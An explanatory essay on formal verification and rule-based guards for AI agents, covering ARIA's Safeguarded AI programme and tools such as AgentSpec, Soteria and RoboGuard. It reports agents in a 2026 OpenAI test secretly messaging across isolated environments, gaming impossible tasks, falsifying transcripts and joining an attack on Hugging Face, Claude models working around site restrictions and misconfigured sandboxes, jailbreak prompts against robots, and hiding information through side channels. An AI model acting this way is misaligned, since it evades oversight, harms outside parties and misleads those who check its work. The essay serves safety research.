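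Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, thinks that even the modelling is hopeless for now. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he said that a machine able to verify that DNA is safe for humans would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Steve Omohundro, who had proposed provably safe synthesis machines with Max Tegmark, replied in a comment on Ammann's post that he and Tegmark never meant the machine to judge safety. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would provably refuse to make anything else.

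That is a much easier problem, and an incomplete list is also less dangerous. A machine that blocks only listed dangers will make any danger the list omits, whereas an omission from a list of allowed sequences only prevents someone from making a harmless sequence until the board approves it. Uber's software ignored unclassified objects unless they were directly in the car's path, and the opposite default would have made it slow down for them. An allowed list is practical for a laboratory that uses a limited range of sequences, but a car can't stop for everything its designers failed to list. The board can also still approve a dangerous sequence by mistake.

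The harder problem that critics raise appears in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Omohundro also co-wrote. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system verifies whether a given sequence's risk of harmful applications stays below a set limit. That would require a model of biology.

### Has the difficulty only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds makes the general objection that a proof relative to a world model has "just moved" the problem "around a bit", because developers still have to convince others that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

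Fonseca and colleagues' audit of proved software partly supports him, since most of the bugs were in code just outside the proofs. The difficulty had moved there, but it had also become smaller, because auditors could concentrate on a few hundred lines. Threat modelling is not a full substitute either. Uber's staff had identified the threat from jaywalkers, but the company's software did not account for it. A written specification at least gives inspectors a chance to notice such a gap.

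Hatfield-Dodds also objects that formal tools cannot handle the billions of numbers inside a modern neural network. Ammann largely agrees but considers this irrelevant, because the proof is about the system's outputs and the world model. Omohundro explains in the same comment that the AI system may run any computation, but it must submit its solution with a proof that the solution meets the specification. A simple program, the gatekeeper, checks the proof and lets the solution through only if the proof is valid. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so the gatekeeper can be small enough for people to verify.

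Dalrymple and colleagues also respond to doubts about world models by arguing that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model simply makes them explicit. This is a fair point against developers who rely on testing alone, since they assume that future conditions will resemble the tests. But a model makes explicit only the assumptions its authors wrote down.

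Their other answer is less convincing. They argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which requires an accurate model of the world, so such a model must be possible. But an attacker needs to understand only the plan it uses, while a verifier has to be right about every plan it approves. A system can also cause harm because its model is wrong, as when the Cruise car misread its surroundings and dragged a woman.

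In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls the proposal "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. He supports monitoring AI systems as they run, but thinks it would be pointless if anyone really believed the guarantee. That is too harsh on conditional guarantees. They don't apply once the model fails, so it makes sense to monitor for that failure. But his remark does show why "guaranteed safe" is a misleading name, and a commenter who works on the approach agrees about the name.

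Hatfield-Dodds also complains that advocates defend the method's feasibility by talking about simple, closed settings, and its importance by talking about powerful general AI. Ammann does consider the method unpromising for chatbots and best for fields with solid scientific foundations, such as managing power grids or supply chains. She argues that many narrow applications could still protect infrastructure against people or AI systems that attack it. This is a good reason to fund the work, but protecting infrastructure is a different aim from proving that a general AI system is safe.

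By 2026 the two sides were closer to agreeing on where the difficulty lies. In *Safeguarded AI*, the current plan for a British research programme, Ammann expects AI agents to do most of the proving. She writes that as they do, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to audit carefully. Hatfield-Dodds made a similar point in his talk, but as a reason for doubt, whereas Ammann treats the problem as a task for better tools.

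### An optimiser can look for the model's mistakes

Omohundro also puts the burden of proof on the critics. He argues that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, because powerful AI will probably find and exploit every weakness in it. That is a good reason to use proofs to rule out as many weaknesses as possible. But an AI that can find weaknesses in unproved software might also find false assumptions behind a proof.

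A capable optimiser compares many plans and picks the one that scores best, which may be one that the world model gets wrong. The machines in the engineering record rarely faced this problem. Nobody towed a pickup through Phoenix to exploit a gap in Waymo's predictions, or put a crane in Tolleson to obstruct drones, so engineers could treat such encounters as more or less random and estimate how often they would happen.

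Suppose one in every 10,000 plans a verifier approves is harmful in a way the verifier's model misses. The table shows how the chance that an AI system chooses a harmful plan depends on how many approved plans it compares and whether the harmful ones score better.

| Approved plans compared | Harmful plans score no better on average | Harmful plans always score best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
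| 100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 99.995% |

The model is equally accurate in every row. A longer search adds no risk if harm is unrelated to the score, but if harmful plans score better, even a very accurate model can fail almost every time. This can happen without the AI system intending any harm, simply because it chooses plans with high scores.

Real cases will usually fall between the two columns, but there are reasons to expect a link. Safety restrictions often reduce performance, and a plan that escapes a restriction can avoid that loss. In the mine-pump test, the learning program without a shield earned the highest reward of all the controllers and never kept the guarantees. Waymo's cars may have shown a mild form of the same effect, since software that mainly counts obstacles would rate a closed freeway lane highly. Dalrymple and colleagues describe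 the general problem as Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate when the AI system is good at planning.

Human attackers already search for assumptions that proofs leave out. Dalrymple and colleagues report that some attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proofs about the software could still be correct because they did not cover those properties. Random faults might have taken a very long time to reveal the same weakness.

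The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ is also valid only if ε is an upper limit for the steps the AI system actually chooses. An estimate of ε from ordinary operation could be far too low. The Good-Turing estimate and the rule of three could be too low for the same reason, since both rely on future events resembling past ones, and even a million safe runs with a weak optimiser are not good evidence about a stronger one.

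The proposal reduces the problem in several ways. A worst-case proof covers every plan the model allows, so a longer search within the model can't find a violation. To violate the specification, the AI system would have to find something the model rules out or leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues also require a specification that can be completely satisfied, so the system has no reason to keep pushing for a higher score. In the example above, an AI system that took the first approved plan would face the 0.01 percent risk in the top row.

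Ammann offers a stricter defence against an AI system that hides harmful information or effects in a correct answer. The verifier could demand a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system could then only give that answer or decline, which would convey at most one bit of information. This would work for some mathematical problems, but few practical problems have only one correct solution. Commenters on her post asked what share of economically valuable work would qualify, and noted that the system could also send information through its response time or energy use. A proof about the answer's text would not cover either channel.

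Ammann limits the proposal to AI systems that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. This excludes some of the most extreme unknown hazards. But the attacks on verified hardware used only known physical effects that the proofs had left out.

### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work on the proposal since mid-2024. Its programme, also called Safeguarded AI, has a budget of £59 million. Dalrymple, its first director, wanted to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would help build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper.

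ARIA changed that plan in November 2025, when it stopped choosing a team to develop specialised AI systems for the programme. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations, and that he now expected many of the capabilities he had planned to fund to appear soon anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for this work into tools that help people and AI agents write models and check proofs.

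ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for applications that control physical systems. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the plan had relied on the possibility that high-risk AI would not become openly available, and progress had ruled this out. A gatekeeper can check only the actions that pass through it. If people can run an equally capable model without one, the proof does not protect anyone from that model, much as Volvo's emergency braking system could not help while Uber had it switched off.

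Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple, who remains as a technical adviser. In her May 2026 plan, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. She cites an earlier American programme in which formally verified software, including software on a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. Such proofs have been too laborious for large systems, but she expects AI agents to change this.

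The programme still includes methods from robotics. Its tools should support barrier functions among other kinds of proof certificate, and Ammann wants to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. ARIA also let its existing projects on physical systems finish as planned. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

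The 2026 funding call had one track for building and verifying security-critical components and another for attacking them. The second track is a good idea because attackers can test assumptions that the builders did not know they had made. ARIA's later page, *Funded projects*, lists rolling funding for the first track and shows that some of the theoretical projects have closed while others continue.

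Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, since proofs have their best record in software. Engineers will learn less from it about the claim that Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds dispute most, that people can model the physical and social world well enough to support a strong guarantee. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann has not yet decided whether to open another call for applications before then.

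## Rule-based guards on AI agents

A gatekeeper that requires a proof for every plan is still a research goal, but many AI agents already run behind a simpler filter. An agent here is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as an email program, a payment service or a terminal that runs code. Each tool call is a short piece of structured text, so other software can check it against a list of rules before it runs. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports that most defences shipped with such agents are of this kind. The guard checks only the action, not how the model chose it, as a shield does, but it usually lacks a shield's model of what will happen next.

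### One rule from trigger to enforcement

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for writing such rules. In their example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, who is the user's son. The user may also know other people called Bob, so a rule guards the transfer:

- Trigger: the agent is about to call the transfer tool.
- Check: the recipient is not a verified family member.
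- Enforcement: ask the user to inspect the transfer.

AgentSpec pauses the agent before the call runs and evaluates the check in a few milliseconds. If the recipient is the son, the check is false and the money goes through. If the recipient is Bob, a colleague, the user sees a prompt to approve or stop the transfer. Other rules can end the task, run a preset action or prompt the model to reconsider.

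Whoever writes the check decides what counts as dangerous. This one covers a wrong recipient but not a wrong amount, so if the agent sent the son $10,000 instead of $100, the user would see no prompt.

Wang and his co-authors tested hand-written rules on 750 instructions that asked an agent to do something risky with code. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these. In two of the 25 risk categories, the agent's code did not contain the risk. Excluding those two categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91 percent.

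The researchers then inspected the flagged programs as a user would and let 58 of them run because they seemed harmless. So about one warning in six was a false alarm, even though every instruction in the test asked for something risky. False alarms would make up a much larger share of warnings in ordinary work. Suppose one tool call in 1,000 is harmful, and the rules flag 90 percent of harmful calls and 5 percent of harmless ones. The user would see about 51 warnings per 1,000 calls, 50 of them false alarms.

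In household-robot tasks, the rules stopped every hazardous action, while the share of safe tasks that the robot completed fell only from 59 to 54 percent. However, the researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test. Rules that a language model wrote from a tenth of the code cases caught 87 percent of the risky code in the rest. Some of the misses involved sensitive system files that resembled the listed ones but were not on the list. One machine-written rule for the robot was too broad and banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a plant.

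### Checking the plan as well as the action

Blocking an agent halfway through a task can also do harm. Suppose an agent cancels a flight to book a better one, and the guard blocks the new booking because it is over budget. The passenger now has no flight, even though every action that ran was within the rules.

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) restores some of the planning ahead that shields provide. The agent first writes a plan, and a verifier checks that every path through it obeys the rules and can reach an end. The rules can govern the order of actions, such as requiring the agent to confirm that a passenger has not yet flown any part of a reservation before cancelling it. If a plan skips that step, the verifier rejects it before any tool runs, and the agent must repair it.

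A monitor still tests each tool call, because the model may stray from its plan. In 50 airline tasks with plan verification but no monitor, one model committed 12 violations and another 22.

The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models tested. The last three columns count only tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule.

| Tasks | No guard, all completed | No guard, rules kept | AgentSpec, rules kept | Soteria, rules kept |
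|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail orders | 53.5% | 46.5% | 37.7% | 90.4% |
| Long file and document tasks | 30.2% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

For bookings and orders, the verified plan made the agent safer and more useful. With a guard, the agent completed fewer of the long tasks, but more of them properly. Newer models would probably do better on these.

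With Soteria, none of the four models broke a rule in any of the 207 tasks. With AgentSpec, the share of tasks without a violation ranged from 46.5 to 93 percent. Soteria's perfect score is almost guaranteed by its design, because the monitor blocks calls that would violate the same rules used for scoring. The score shows that the software works, but it can't show that the rules are right. While auditing their results, He and colleagues had to correct some rules and add missing ones. They also assume that each tool does what its description says. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which presents another guard, likewise warns that its rules don't prove that the policy is complete.

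### A rule against deleting a file

One of AgentSpec's checks detects destructive commands, such as file deletion. Suppose a company uses a similar rule to protect a folder of signed contracts, and someone asks the agent to prepare a blank template. The agent opens a signed contract, replaces the text with the template and saves the file under its old name. This destroys the contract, but the rule doesn't apply because the agent didn't use a delete command.

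The agent need not have been trying to get around the rule, which named an action when the company cared about an effect. The obvious repair is to forbid overwriting too, but then the agent can't save ordinary edits:

| Rule | Agent deletes a contract | Agent overwrites a contract | Agent saves a requested edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block deletion | blocked | contract lost | allowed |
| Block deletion and overwriting | blocked | blocked | needlessly blocked |
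| Keep the old version before any change | recoverable | recoverable | allowed |

The third rule works best because every change to the file has to go through the storage system, much as every fall of the quadrotor had to show up in its vertical acceleration. It works only if the agent can't alter the old versions and someone notices the loss before the system discards them.

This kind of rule is easier to find for cars, because a car can run into something only by moving. An agent that can write and run programs can do damage in far more ways. Harm can also come from a sequence of ordinary steps. Reading a private file and publishing a document are both normal, but publishing the private file's contents may be a serious leak. With 20 tools there are 400 possible sequences of two calls and 8,000 of three, even without counting differences in what the calls contain.

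Keeping old versions doesn't help with a leak, because nobody can recall a copy that someone else has read. Whether a message is a leak depends on what it means and who receives it, and no sensor measures that the way radar measures distance.

### Starting from the losses

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) try to find such harms with STPA, a hazard analysis that works backwards from losses. In their example, an agent resolves calendar conflicts for a user, who adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent emails the user's colleague Bob and tells him the reason.

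No attacker is involved, and each tool does its job. The analysis reaches a rule in four steps:

1. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss.
2. An email about one event could cause that loss if it contained details of another.
3. Notification emails should therefore contain only the essential details of their own event, unless the user agrees to more.
4. In a form that software can enforce, the details of an event are private to anyone not attending it, information derived from them is at least as private, and no email may contain data that is private to its recipient.

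The last step cleverly checks attendance rather than meaning, so the guard doesn't need to recognise that a medical term is sensitive. The same rule protects a job interview or a surprise party.

However, the agent chose the new meeting time because of the private appointment, so the rule, read strictly, makes the new time private too, and the agent would have to ask the user before telling Bob when to come. The rule also restricts only the email tool. If the agent used its event-editing tool to put the reason for the change in the meeting's description, Bob could presumably read it there. The company with the contracts had the same problem, since its rule covered one tool and the harm came through another.

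Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in a formal model, not with a working agent. A program searched all sequences of events up to a fixed length. It quickly found leaks without the rules and found none with them, and the modelled agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. The result depends on labels that mark which data is private and which tools can send it outside. The researchers want each tool's supplier to provide these labels. A wrong label would be a sensing error, as when a camera mistakes a person for a shadow.

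They restrict the method to agents with a narrow task, because it is difficult to write precise safety requirements for a general-purpose one.

### Plain-language rules for a robot

A guard can also rely on a second language model to interpret its rules. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, did this with RoboGuard, which checks the plans of robots that take instructions in ordinary language. The designer also writes the rules in ordinary language. The main test used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas.

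The second model uses the robot's current map to turn the rules into formal constraints, such as never driving to a certain region. It is never given the user's request. An ordinary program then rejects the robot's plan if it violates any constraint.

The researchers tried to make a simulated robot carry out seven harmful behaviours, including blocking an emergency exit and driving into a person. They phrased each request in ten ways and used three kinds of surroundings.

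| Kind of request | Unsafe plans, no guard | Unsafe plans, RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Prompt designed to defeat the robot's own safeguards | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Similar prompt from an attacker who can see RoboGuard's internal state | not tested | 5.2% |

RoboGuard also let the robot carry out all the safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, it reduced the success rate of adversarial prompts from 100 percent to zero in 35 attempts. By the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as about 8 percent, and the attempts were variations on only seven requests.

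Ravichandran and his co-authors prove that the guard's output always satisfies the constraints. The remaining failures therefore come from constraints that the second model should have written and didn't, so the proof's usefulness depends on how well that model understands the situation. In some tests, the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. When the researchers stopped it from reasoning step by step, the share of successful attacks in one set of tests rose from 4.3 to 12.8 percent, although the proof and the rules were unchanged.

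The guard also depends on the robot's map. In one run with the real robot, the guard had no constraint against hitting a person until the robot found that person and added them to the map. The guard then wrote the constraint in time, but it would not have protected a person whom the sensors missed.

Broad rules have an advantage over a list of forbidden actions because they can cover hazards, such as hammers, without naming them. But this experiment doesn't show what happens with a hazard that no rule covers. Ravichandran and colleagues also tried two other sets of rules, under which designed prompts still succeeded in only 2.5 percent of cases. For a disaster-response robot, they dropped the privacy rule and tested whether the robot would block exits or enter hazardous areas, both of which the new rules covered. They did not test whether it would spy on people. The closest available figure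 for uncovered hazards is the 13 percent of risky code that AgentSpec's machine-written rules missed, but those cases came from the same risk categories as the examples.

### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone, but some found a way to exchange messages. METR, which evaluates AI systems independently, sent two staff members and an outside researcher to OpenAI to examine the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

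The assumption that agents in separate test environments could not reach each other failed because the environments shared a service that was not designed to keep its users apart. A rule that examined one agent at a time would have had no variable for the group's behavior. According to METR, the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, so tests of single agents would have underestimated what they could do.

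The failure also differed from most failures on the road because the agents were looking for gaps. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they searched for other ways to get a passing score. Such a search makes a small error in a hazard model much more dangerous.

A second assumption, that an agent's record shows what it did, failed on a smaller scale. METR found that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated were falsified in some places. Any guard that relies on earlier actions needs an accurate record of them, and *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* treats such a record as a prerequisite for these rules.

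The other incident was less serious. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. These actions included submitting a sensitive form and working around a restriction on data. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

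Anthropic sorts the cases by behaviour, but two assumptions seem to have failed. One was that an evaluation on the live web would not affect anyone outside it. The other was that the model would stop if one route to a result was closed. In some cases it took another route, as the agent did with the contract. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

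### Allow-lists and limits on reach

Disconnecting an AI agent from the web requires no list of harmful actions, because the agent then can't submit a form on any real site, whatever the form is for. An allow-list, like the one proposed for DNA synthesis machines, doesn't require one either.

Several of AgentSpec's best rules are allow-lists. The transfer rule lets money go to family members without a prompt. Another rule lets the robot pour liquid only onto listed objects, such as houseplants. It stopped 96 risky scenarios in the test without anyone having to anticipate hazards such as laptops, sockets or toasters.

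*NOMOS* (2026) examines guards that let an agent act only on targets the user has named. How much these guards hinder the agent depends on the task. They interfere little with payments and requested bookings, where the user normally names the payee or the flight. They are "prohibitively expensive" for open-ended messaging, because the agent often learns whom to contact only by reading. For example, an assistant asked to find out who is organising a conference and write to them could not send the message.

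*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) reports from field tests that overly narrow rules lead developers to disable the protections entirely. The F-16's designers feared that pilots would do the same after a false pull-up. A common compromise is to ask the user about every doubtful case, but Doshi and colleagues point out that people get used to frequent prompts and stop paying attention.

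An allow-list also depends on each permitted item being safe in every use. A rule that lets an agent pour water on a houseplant may also let it pour boiling water there. A payment to a family member is safe only if the account still belongs to that person. Two permitted actions can also be harmful together, such as reading a private file and publishing a document.

Limiting what an agent can reach works only if the limit is actually enforced. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic searched records of recent evaluations and found no case in which a model broke out of its sandbox, the closed environment for such tests. The company did find that several sandboxes were misconfigured and that models had made use of this, though without compromising any outside system. Engineers can test a boundary like this more easily than they can list everything an agent might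 do outside it. They can try every connection from inside the sandbox and repeat the test whenever the configuration changes. The test still has to include shared services, which may look harmless because each agent has a legitimate reason to use them.

Tight limits suit agents with a narrow job. A booking agent can work with one airline's system, a spending cap and a list of named passengers. A general assistant is useful largely because it can reach many people, files and websites. Cutting that access also makes tests less realistic. A model tested without the live web can't harm real websites, but the test may not show how it would behave on them.
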